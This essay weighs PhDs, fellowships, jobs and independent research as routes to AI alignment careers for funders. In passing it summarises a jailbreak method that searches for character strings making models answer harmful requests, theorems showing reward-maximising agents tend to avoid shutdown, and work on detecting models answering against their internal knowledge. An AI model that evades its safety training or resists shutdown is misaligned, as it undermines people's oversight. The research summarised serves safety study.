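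The harm matters most to the student, but it also affects the funder's calculation. A student who becomes ill may leave research altogether, and will probably do less useful research during the PhD, which raises the break-even multiplier.

### How the alternatives compare

| Route | Mentor's time | Freedom to choose ideas | Length | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Often weekly for years, but varies greatly by supervisor | Wide after the first year or two, unless the funding is for a fixed project | 3 to 7 years | Several papers and a thesis |
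| Research fellowship | Often weekly, for months | Usually a project that a mentor has suggested or helped to shape | 10 weeks to about 15 months | One paper or a shorter write-up |
| Job | Frequent contact with a manager | Often narrow, but varies by team | Open-ended | Papers, software and experiments by a team |
| Independent research | Whatever the researcher can arrange | Complete | Until the money runs out | Varies widely |

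Employees often get more attention than PhD students but less practice at choosing problems, because the organisation has usually set the agenda. Gleave adds that the staff of nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR are often fairly junior and may not be good mentors. But jobs vary a lot. One commenter on Gleave's post joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine learning papers with little mentorship. Their manager mentors them directly, and they ask many colleagues for advice and have spent substantial time on their own research directions. They warned others not to generalise from their unusual case. Another commenter thought that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills at least as well as most PhDs.

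Fellows get attention from very good researchers, but not for long. A ten-week fellowship with weekly meetings gives a fellow about ten chances to hear what an expert thinks of an idea, while a PhD student might get two hundred. Anthropic's fellows start from a mentor's proposal, which helps them produce a paper quickly but gives them more practice at refining ideas than at coming up with them.

Another reader of Gleave's post doubted that mentors are scarce, since so many researchers volunteer to mentor fellows. Someone else replied that these mentors commit for only a few months, whereas good taste probably takes years to develop. Some of these relationships do continue, and one former MATS fellow had been discussing research regularly with their mentor for almost two years since the programme matched them. If that were common, a fellowship could lead to something much like PhD supervision,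 but nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

Independent researchers have the most freedom and the least help. Gleave thinks the lack of help matters only a little in fields such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, where experiments give quick results, but far more in fields where an idea takes months to test. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that PhD students have roughly the same freedom, plus a supervisor, collaborators, computing and steadier money. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that independent research would be a worse option even for many very proficient applicants whom MATS turns down. One former fellow who tried it called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Even the former student who argues against PhDs considers it very risky and says most people who try it struggle.

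### What happens to fellows

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is the best survey of fellows, but also the oldest. MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently. People who have left the field are probably less likely to reply, so the true share working on alignment may be lower. It would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment and 90% if all of them were.

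MATS has published newer figures, but they are harder to interpret. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers in four years, about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but it gives no response rate and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey write-up has a table showing 83–100% of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, but its summary gives 50–80% or more.

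MATS has a list of papers by past fellows, which doesn't depend on who answers a survey. According to the counts in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 146 of the 199 fellows listed from the fifth, sixth and seventh programmes (73%) had published at least one paper after the programme. Only 12 of the 87 from the ninth programme had done so, but they had been given about six months to publish.

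Anthropic's figures are self-reported. Its fellowship started with 10 to 15 fellows, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and more than 80% of that first group produced papers. Anthropic now reports that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship. The share may have fallen because the programme became less selective or its mentors busier as it grew, or because recent fellows haven't had time to publish. In an advertisement for someone to run the programme, Anthropic wrote that this and similar programmes had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires, which is strong evidence that fellowships work as a route into at least one important team.

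Fellows' publications are weaker evidence that they learned much, because these programmes choose very capable people. Kidd put MATS's acceptance rate in its earlier years at about 15%. In 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. MATS also tried to predict from applications which fellows would publish. In comparisons between a fellow who published and one who didn't, its model gave the one who published a higher score about three times in four. In the two most recent programmes it examined, the best predictor was whether the person had published before. The groups were small, and MATS expects the model to do worse on new applicants, but the result suggests that many fellows would have published without the programme.

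The fellows' accounts are mixed. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but "possibly" could cover almost any probability. Only 8% said MATS had made the work much better. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. They valued the teaching, but many also valued having something to show employers. In 2024, 82% of respondents rated their peers as a major source of value and 72% rated their mentors that way, which fits Shah's suggestion that people learn a lot from each other.

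None of these figures measures how many fellows became research leads. Someone can publish a good paper on a mentor's idea without learning to choose the next idea themselves. The 10% who co-founded startups are the most encouraging sign, since founders usually have to set a direction. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wouldn't exist without MATS. But some of these founders may have been able to lead before they joined. In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents already had a PhD, and others were partway through one.

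MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. Some said that three months is often too short to tell which fellows can work independently and which do well only under close supervision.

### Do most research leads have PhDs?

80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs. Gleave says that most leads at AI companies "seem to", and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says only that they often do. None of them gives a count. The former student in Germany names two important exceptions, Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and the head of Anthropic's interpretability team. They show that someone can reach the top of the field without a PhD, but two cases are too few to estimate the overall share. Most research leads probably do have PhDs, but without a staff survey or a count of team leaders it's hard to say whether the share is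 60% or 95%.

Even if 95% of research leads had PhDs, that wouldn't show that the PhD made them leads. Suppose that in 2015, 1,000 equally capable people set out to become research leads. 800 do PhDs because there are few other routes, and 200 find another route. If 10% of each group succeed, 80 of the 100 leads will have PhDs, although the degree made no difference to anyone's chances.

This is roughly the situation in which today's senior researchers started. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning PhD to anyone able to get one. He said the field was most short of people with that training, and that the safety team would love to hire more of them, or people with equivalent experience. MATS didn't run its first programme until the winter of 2021–22, and Anthropic launched its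 Fellows Program in December 2024. Leike has since endorsed the Fellows Program, which doesn't require a PhD. Gleave thinks it takes five years to become a lead, and fellows from the first MATS programme are only now reaching five years, so it's too early to expect many senior leads who trained this way.

The people who did PhDs were also a selected group. Applicants to top programmes often have to publish research before they start, and people who can do that at 22 would probably do well in many jobs. Gleave has seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors become good researchers, but admits that admissions may explain a lot of this.

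The best test would be an experiment. The person who asked about the causal effect of a PhD suggested randomly assigning people who couldn't decide whether to accept an offer, but thought this would be slow and a bit silly. A funder could more cheaply compare applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off for a fellowship or doctoral grant, who are probably about equally good. Following both groups for five years and counting how many led their own research would give a much better estimate of what the training adds than any of the figures above. This would need a lot of applicants, though, and the answer might come too late to be useful.

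### Which route suits which role

For research contributors, the evidence clearly favours a job, or a fellowship for those who can't get one yet.

For people who want to become empirical research leads, the evidence slightly favours a PhD, provided they have a supervisor who knows the topic and other people nearby who care about alignment. Weekly feedback plausibly helps them learn, and most alternatives offer either less mentoring or less freedom. But the supervisor matters more than the degree, so a job on a team whose manager lets junior people try their own ideas is probably better than a PhD with a supervisor who rarely has time. The case for a PhD is weaker in interpretability, where experiments are quick and two of the best-known leads never did a PhD.

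The case for a PhD is stronger for theoretical research. A mathematical idea about systems that don't exist yet may never get a clear experimental test, so a researcher depends more on other people's judgement. Theorists also have fewer jobs to learn in. 80,000 Hours thinks that most junior roles in theoretical AI safety are probably at universities, many of them PhD places.

Independent research suits people who have a track record, have worked well alone and have found someone to give them regular feedback. Few beginners meet all three conditions.

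Demand for these roles may change before a student graduates. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. But a majority of the technical ones expected that within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments, people who can come up with new agendas would become more valuable. That would strengthen the case for training research leads, although a student who enrols now will still be partway through the PhD by then.

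People can also combine these routes. Gleave suggests that a future lead might first work as an engineer for a year or two, which could let them skip the early part of a PhD, when students mostly help with other people's projects. Some people do a fellowship during the PhD. One MATS alumnus went back to Imperial College London to turn an idea from the programme into a PhD project, and another paused a PhD to work on alignment at Anthropic.

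A funder of PhDs should assess the supervisor as carefully as the student. Gleave and the former student in Germany both tell applicants to talk to a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. A funder could also talk to those students before making a grant, and ask how often the supervisor meets them, whether they can choose their own projects, and when the supervisor last talked them out of a bad idea.

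## Doing alignment research inside a university

To test whether a new training method makes AI models more honest, a PhD student needs the supervisor's permission and enough computing power to train a model. That model has to resemble the ones AI companies are building, or the result may not matter, and reviewers have to think the result is worth publishing. Each of these conditions can be harder to meet at a university than at an AI company, and each failed project lowers the value of the work done during the PhD.

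### Who chooses the topic

Students paid from a professor's grant have to work on roughly what it funds. Students with their own funding have more choice, but they still depend on their supervisor's advice. If a supervisor hates an idea, the student probably won't pursue it even if it's good, as the former student in Germany points out in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*.

Professors also have to satisfy funders. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. The foundation made about a fifth fewer new grants, although its total funding held steady. Universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence when they decide on promotions, so Allen and Taufer worry that professors will choose topics that attract money over topics they think matter more. Allen and Taufer have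 no data on how often this happens, but a professor whose proposals mostly fail has an obvious reason to stay close to what funders ask for.

Someone who enrols hoping to switch to alignment later can lose a lot of time. Alex Turner started a PhD at Oregon State University in 2016 and at first worked on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner recalls deciding in 2018 that he would risk expulsion to take an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at UC Berkeley. He then found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, whatever happened to his funding. By then about two of his six years had passed. A doctoral grant would probably make switching easier, since a professor takes less of a risk on a student who brings funding.

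### What reviewers reward

PhD students need publications for their thesis and their next job. Conference reviewers mainly ask whether a paper is new and its proofs or experiments support its claims. They don't usually ask whether the result would help control an AI system far more capable than today's.

This gives students a reason to choose projects that reliably produce a paper within months. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, and found that the median project took 123 days. A student who spends three years finding out that an idea doesn't work may have little to show reviewers, even if the result saves other researchers years of work.

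The former student in Germany says that academics often react to an idea by asking whether it would make a popular paper, and thinks very few academic papers affect the world. Researchers at a company can put a solution straight into use. This is one person's impression, and they admit that other organisations have similar pressures.

Peer review is a particularly weak check on alignment theory. A reviewer can confirm that a proof is valid, but the proof may describe AI systems that nobody will ever build. Turner kept proving theorems about a familiar problem because he enjoyed it, and now thinks he should have moved on much earlier. But he doesn't blame reviewers. He worried more about upvotes and criticism on LessWrong, so he might well have made the same mistake as an independent researcher.

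### How much computing students have

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs). *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers, most of them PhD students, in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their university's cluster three out of five or lower. One said that the wait for GPUs could be two or three days.

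That survey was small and spread partly by word of mouth, but Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in conference papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. The true figure may be a little higher. Few papers state how many GPUs were used, and where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors reported using more than the paper stated.

Four GPUs are enough to run or adapt many existing models, but not to train a large one from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long pre-training, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most compute, would take on four A100s, a common data-centre GPU. A model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would take 18 days, and one with 6.9 billion would take 170 days. A student could train the smaller model once or twice for a paper, but training ten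 versions of the larger one to compare them would take nearly all of a five-year PhD.

Most research doesn't require this. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop, gives four to eight H100s, a newer GPU, as typical for running an existing model or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). According to the report, few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. In the sample that Hao and colleagues studied, only 13% of papers focused on pre-training, and only these used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

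The table shows roughly what a student with four to eight GPUs can do. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, and reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding some of its outputs.

| Research | Main requirement | Feasible for a typical student? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Time and mathematical skill | Yes |
| Interpretability on small models | Running a model and recording its internal activity | Yes |
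| Benchmarks and red-teaming | Many queries to existing models | Usually, if someone pays for the queries |
| Small fine-tuning runs | Hours or days of training | Yes, for models with up to several billion parameters |
| How pre-training data affects safety | Many training runs from scratch | Only for models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer |
| Reinforcement learning on a leading model | The model itself and a very large cluster | No |

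Some important questions fall in the last two rows. If models learn to deceive their overseers only once they are very capable, experiments on small models won't reveal that deception. A student can show that a safety method works on a model with 7 billion parameters, but someone with far more computing power has to be willing to test it on a larger one.

Published papers don't show the full effect of limited computing on research, because they don't mention experiments that never happened. The former student in Germany regularly thought of experiments and dropped them for lack of computing. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57.4% of participants said that they had been unable to run experiments for the same reason. However, in *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed over 500 AI researchers and found more concern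 about talent and data than about computing.

Governments have started to help universities get computing power. In the UK, 43 universities have run 414 projects on two public AI supercomputers (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). An official evaluation found that the machines had enough capacity during the period it covered, but that demand was starting to approach the limit. An American pilot scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

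A funder can fix a shortage of GPUs more easily than it can change a supervisor's interests. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024, and several students could share one.

### Open models and company access

A student can't see inside a model that a company keeps private, even with more GPUs. Outsiders can usually send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access includes the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it freely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that white-box access allows more accurate tests but also makes the model easier to steal. Even professional evaluators rarely get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that their access is often black-box and at the developer's discretion, and that it rarely starts more than a few weeks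 before a model's launch.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give students white-box access without permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can't train on the questions. Even a ten-month lag isn't much of a handicap for a student studying, for example, how language models represent facts.

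The best open-weight models are too large for most students, though. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 A100s. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents could not combine GPUs from several machines. So students don't need a company's permission to study open-weight models, but those with four GPUs are still limited to much smaller ones.

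Open weights also give students only the final model. To find out when a model began to cheat on its tasks, a student needs copies from earlier in training and details of the rewards, which companies seldom release.

Company access schemes help with some alignment projects. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reviewed ten schemes that were open to academics in September 2026, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Most offer credits or subscriptions, which make benchmarks and red-teaming cheaper but don't let a student look inside the model. Six of the ten don't state how long access lasts. Lavinda also won 25 places in an access scheme for a research group at an American university, which required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request for approval, the university had sent no substantive reply.

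Students at a university can have trouble finding out which alignment problems are urgent. People at AI companies hear about new safety failures immediately, and they know what evidence would persuade the people in charge. A student may learn about the same failure months later from a paper, or never. Internships and mentors at companies can help, but a student who learns something confidential may not be able to publish it.

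### What independence allows

University researchers have more freedom to publish results that a company would dislike. In late 2020, Google told employees who had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models to withdraw it or remove their names. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected and lost her job, though Google called it a resignation. Two of her co-authors, the professor Emily Bender and the PhD student Angelina McMillan-Major, were at the University of Washington and did not answer to Google. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021.

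That paper was mostly about bias, environmental costs and misleading text, but a study showing that a company's safety training doesn't work could easily cause the same conflict. AI companies publish some unflattering findings about their own models, but outsiders can't tell how many they hold back, so it's valuable to have some researchers whose salaries don't depend on those companies.

Academics aren't fully independent either. Among papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, 29% had corporate money. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector for computing. A student who relies on free credits from a company might hesitate to publish an attack on its model. A doctoral grant with its own computing budget would make it easier to publish such work.

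Students can also spend years on ideas with no product use, as long as their supervisor agrees. Turner's thesis is a good example.

### Three results by PhD students

**Turner's power-seeking theorems.** Some researchers had long suspected that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain power and avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for a simplified agent that always chooses the actions that earn it the most reward.

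In a small example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in a state the agent can reach only by running. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under three quarters of the assignments, although none of them rewards survival for its own sake. The theorems extend this reasoning to any environment with the right symmetries, and Turner (2022), the finished thesis, extends it to many agents that don't choose perfectly.

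The 2021 paper came out about five years after Turner enrolled and three after he switched to AI safety. NeurIPS, a leading conference, gave two of his papers a spotlight. Someone who commented on his retrospective had often shown the power-seeking paper to researchers at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper persuaded them more than an older, informal essay on the same idea. So academic approval was useful here, even if Turner cared too much about looking respectable.

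Turner called the work more useful than nothing, but couldn't imagine anyone saying that alignment would have gone unsolved without it. He later wrote that the 2021 paper mistakenly assumes that trained agents aim at reward. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also examines how much such theorems tell us about whether AI is an existential threat.

Collin Burns was in the second year of a PhD at UC Berkeley when Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, without relying on its output. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a small program to use the model's internal activity to assign each version a probability of being true. They didn't give the program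 the right answers. They trained it only to make the two probabilities add up to about one and to avoid giving both versions 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" introduced a method for reading answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activations. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers. This result suggested a way to detect when a model gives a false answer despite representing the correct one internally.

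A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many features other than truth satisfy the same conditions. When they added one of two random words to each prompt, the method often detected the word instead of the answer. The original method doesn't reliably find what a model knows, but it gave other researchers a specific idea to test and correct.

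Burns went on to OpenAI, where he, Izmailov and colleagues ran an experiment that an ordinary PhD student couldn't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2 to study whether people could supervise an AI smarter than they are. GPT-4 did better than its weak teacher, though usually not as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Students can repeat the experiment with small open models, but they can't create the large gap in capability between teacher and pupil that it was designed to study.

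Andy Zou was a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for strings of characters that make a model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. They ran it on small open models, where they could see how each change to the string affected the model. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but rarely on Claude 2. The team warned the companies before publishing.

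The students needed neither permission nor access to the commercial models' weights to do this, and the result embarrassed several companies. Other researchers adopted the attack as a standard test of new defences. Zou and two of the professors on the paper later founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems.

These projects suited a university because they needed little computing. Turner needed almost none, and Burns and Zou worked with models that fit on a few GPUs. But these are famous successes, so they don't show how useful the average student's work is.

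### Grants that ignore academic approval

Some of the most important alignment research may not suit academic reviewers, especially early attempts to work out what the problem is. In an online discussion of exploratory PhDs, one participant proposed that funders state in the grant that its purpose is to find "new approaches to core problems in AGI alignment", and that journals, conferences and professors can't judge whether a student has succeeded. Students could still try to impress academics, but they would know that this was a separate goal.

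The same person criticised the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, a doctoral grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The fellowship asks applicants for a technical specification of their research, but people can't specify an approach they haven't found yet. It also asks for an adviser who will confirm support for the student's work on existential safety. The critic accepted that this is necessary, but thought professors have an incentive to promise support to get the money. They knew something about roughly a dozen professors on the institute's list, and guessed that only one or two of them would gladly supervise truly exploratory work.

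A student who follows this advice still has to pass the qualifying exam and write a thesis that a committee accepts, but a thesis usually needs only two or three major contributions. At the median of 123 days per project, three would take about a year if everything went well, though classes, teaching and failed projects might stretch that to three years. An American student could then have two years or more for work that may never produce a paper, while a British student on three years of funding would have almost no time for it.

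The student would also need a supervisor who agrees to this, and would finish with fewer publications than their peers. Having fewer publications matters less for a student who wants to work at an alignment nonprofit than for one who wants to be a professor.

Another participant asked why such a student should do a PhD at all, since it's easier to escape academic incentives by not enrolling. They thought the degree made more sense where a professor has deep expertise the student needs and lets them explore freely, and that this was more likely in mathematics than in machine learning. A grantmaker in the discussion, though, wasn't sure it would help to give talented young researchers one to three years of unconditional funding if they had no good mentor and no way to tell whether they were making progress.

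The grantmaker's concern also applies to the original proposal. If reviewers and professors can't judge the work, the funder has to find someone who can. Otherwise, a student close to an important idea will look much like one who has been stuck for three years. Every few months, a funder could pay an experienced alignment researcher outside the university to read the student's work and argue with the student about it.

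A statement from the funder wouldn't change what the supervisor expects. Before the grant starts, the funder could ask the supervisor to put in writing how many papers the thesis needs and how much of the student's time is free for work that may never become a paper.

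## Credentials, professorships and the field's capacity in ten years

A funder can make that kind of agreement only if a professor is willing to supervise alignment research. 80,000 Hours says that aspiring professors will definitely need a PhD. Most other employers in the field care much less about the degree.

### Which jobs require a PhD

In 2024, commenters on the post by Gleave and colleagues thought Google DeepMind was the only leading AI company that required a PhD. One of them added that it had only ever done so for research scientists, not research engineers. DeepMind has since relaxed this for at least some scientists. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026), a job advertisement from June, requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. Its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026), an advertisement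 from the same month for a more senior role, calls for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, plus six years in machine learning and at least one publication.

OpenAI's requirements vary similarly. Its advert for *Researcher, Alignment*, which was online in November 2026, says a suitable candidate has a PhD or equivalent research experience. Its advert for *Researcher, Alignment Science* names no degree and suggests that applicants could show their ability through maths contests or competitive programming. Anthropic wants a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, though its advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists formal credentials among the things candidates don't need.

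These advertisements list minimum requirements, which may be well below what successful applicants have. "Equivalent experience" could mean several years of published research, which is hard to get outside a PhD. A PhD may not be enough either, because for the loss-of-control job DeepMind also requires experience in a frontier AI research environment, which most new graduates lack.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by a former PhD student, calls AI safety "very non-credentialist", meaning that employers care about good work and not much about where someone did it. 80,000 Hours thinks a PhD helps show that someone is suited to research, but adds that being the sort of person who could get one also helps. If so, some of the degree's value as a signal comes from being admitted, and a student who leaves early keeps that value.

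Government bodies that test AI models are at least as relaxed about degrees. The UK's AI Security Institute named no degree when it recruited for its Model Transparency team this summer. In its job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, it asked for a record of good work, which could include blog posts, and counted training at MATS or a similar programme in an applicant's favour. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), doesn't let applicants for research posts on its Agent Security team use education to qualify at all. Research done during a PhD would probably still count, because CAISI accepts unpaid experience.

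The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, expects to fill about 40 contract posts in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires a law degree for legal officers but doesn't mention a PhD for technology specialists, who include experts in alignment and interpretability.

A doctorate matters more for one part of American policy work, the fellowships through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in government. According to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*, applicants need a doctorate, or a master's in engineering plus three years of experience, and must be US citizens. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) reports that the AAAS added a group of fellows working on AI in the legislative branch for 2026–27. Someone with an alignment PhD could use this route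 to bring technical knowledge to Congress. But a master's or law degree takes much less time and is often enough for a policy career, so few people should do a PhD mainly for this reason.

For most alignment jobs, the credential alone is a poor reason to fund a PhD. Professorships are the exception, and they matter because professors train other people.

### How one grant could produce many researchers

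The argument is that some graduates funded by doctoral grants become professors, and each professor trains new students for decades. A university pays most of a professor's salary, and public grants pay many of the students. If the university would otherwise have appointed someone who works on, say, computer graphics, the field gains a whole research group at little cost to the original funder. The former student similarly argues that someone who takes a PhD place may displace a student with no interest in AI safety, whereas an AI safety nonprofit that hired them would otherwise have hired another safety researcher.

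To see how long this takes, suppose a funder pays for 20 students who enrol in September 2027 and take the American median of 5.7 years to finish. One in ten becomes a professor after two years as a postdoc, a temporary research job. Each professor takes on a first student a year later and another every year after that, eventually reaching a group of five or six, close to the EPFL average.

The second column of dates in the table shows a much faster route, with four-year PhDs and no postdoc.

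| Stage | American route | Fast European route |
|---|---|---|
| Funded student enrols | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Funded student graduates | Spring 2033 | Autumn 2031 |
| Graduate becomes a professor | Autumn 2035 | Autumn 2031 |
| Professor's first student enrols | Autumn 2036 | Autumn 2032 |
| Professor's first student graduates | Spring 2042 | Autumn 2036 |

On the American route, the first second-generation researcher starts in 2036 and graduates in 2042, almost 15 years after the grant began. In autumn 2037, ten years after the start, the two professors have four students between them and no graduates. By the end of 2047 they have trained 12. So nearly all the capacity the grants add within ten years is the 20 recipients themselves.

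This makes the argument weak on short timelines. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't already, and has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the first second-generation student has a 29% chance of enrolling before it arrives and a 13% chance of graduating before then. If it has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years instead, those chances are 54% and 36%. The fast European route raises the chance of graduating in the five-year case to 29%, but few people will become professors straight after a four-year PhD.

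Fellowships can produce a second generation sooner. Someone who finishes a fellowship in 2028 and goes straight into an alignment job might be ready to mentor fellows by 2031, and those fellows could be working full-time by 2032. They would get months of mentoring instead of years, from someone with less experience than a professor. But someone who expects AI in the early 2030s should probably prefer a second generation that takes four years to produce over a better-trained one that takes fifteen.

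### Where the chain can break

The assumption that one in ten graduates becomes a professor is a guess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada took academic jobs in 2024, but those jobs include postdocs, many of whom never become professors. Even if the guess is right, a small programme could easily produce no professors. The chance of that is 12% with 20 students and 59% with five.

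Professors also have to stay in academia. In 2024, a commenter on Gleave's post worried that many academics willing to supervise AI safety students were "evaporating into industry positions". The pay gap makes this plausible. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. It also found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more.

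In the example, if each professor had a 10% chance of leaving every year, about half would be gone before their first student graduated. A professor who joins an alignment team at a company may do better research there, with more computing power and better access to models. But the professor's students must find a new supervisor, who may not know the topic, and the university may hire a replacement who doesn't work on alignment.

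New graduates, by contrast, have increasingly gone into academia. Stanford HAI counts 280 new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who went into academia rose from 79 to 145. The *AI Index* therefore questions the popular idea of an academic "brain drain". But its evidence covers only first jobs, so it would miss a professor who left after ten years or a 2024 postdoc who has since joined OpenAI.

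In computing as a whole, the share of PhD graduates going into industry looks more stable. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the US and Canada that award PhDs. Among graduates of American universities whose jobs were known, 60.4% went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025.

A new professor also needs money for students. The Computing Research Association found that 15% fewer computer science PhD students started in 2025 than in 2024, although international applications to the departments it tracks had risen by 88% since 2022. An alignment professor should find applicants easily but may struggle to pay them. A funder that wants more second-generation researchers could therefore help an existing professor take on extra students, who would graduate about nine years sooner than if the funder waited for its own PhD students to become professors.

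Most of the 20 graduates in the example will probably join companies or nonprofits. The chain of training continues as long as they keep training people there. Most mentors at MATS and in Anthropic's fellowship are researchers who work outside universities, and a research lead at a company also trains junior colleagues. But training students is part of a professor's job, while a company can move a good mentor to urgent work on its next model.

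### Universities or companies

Commenters in the same 2024 discussion disagreed about which institutions would train the next generation of researchers. One wrote that only universities would produce good researchers at scale over the next few years, and that MATS was impressive but tiny. Another replied that they would bet on companies training many more alignment researchers than universities, although they weren't happy about it.

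The first commenter asked whether "training" meant companies teaching alignment to people who already had master's degrees and PhDs, or hiring people with a bachelor's degree and turning them into researchers. From what they had heard through friends, Google and DeepMind didn't seem a natural place for the second kind. The reply was that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs, and that these people got at least some research mentorship.

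Companies do not publish how many alignment researchers they have trained from scratch, but their 2026 job advertisements suggest that they train some and prefer to hire people who already know how to do research. OpenAI has advertised a safety job that requires no previous safety or alignment experience, so it is willing to teach the subject. But for its Alignment Science team it wants people who "do not need close day-to-day handholding", which rules out most beginners.

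Fellowships have changed the number of people trained in alignment research more than jobs have. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025, and MATS made about 120 offers for a single programme in 2026. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted only about 440 new AI PhDs with jobs in industry, academia or government, and most of them probably worked on something other than alignment. Companies and nonprofits very likely now train more people to do alignment research than universities do.

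They might not have been able to do it without universities, which had already taught some MATS fellows to do research during their PhDs. The number of fellows also doesn't show how many will become research leads. The person who bet on companies was probably right about research contributors, but it's too early to tell about leads.

If companies train most of the field, the field will depend on a few competing employers that can change their priorities quickly. A company under financial pressure could close its fellowship within months, while a tenured professor can keep supervising alignment students through a bad year. This is a good reason to keep some training at universities, even if it costs more per person.

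### If AI takes longer than expected

Suppose funders had decided in 2023 that transformative AI would arrive by 2030, and had stopped paying to train research leads. If training a lead takes five years, new ones would stop appearing in 2028. Funders who noticed the mistake in 2030 could start again, but the next leads wouldn't be ready until 2035. By 2033 the field would have a growing number of people to supervise but would have gained no new supervisors in five years.

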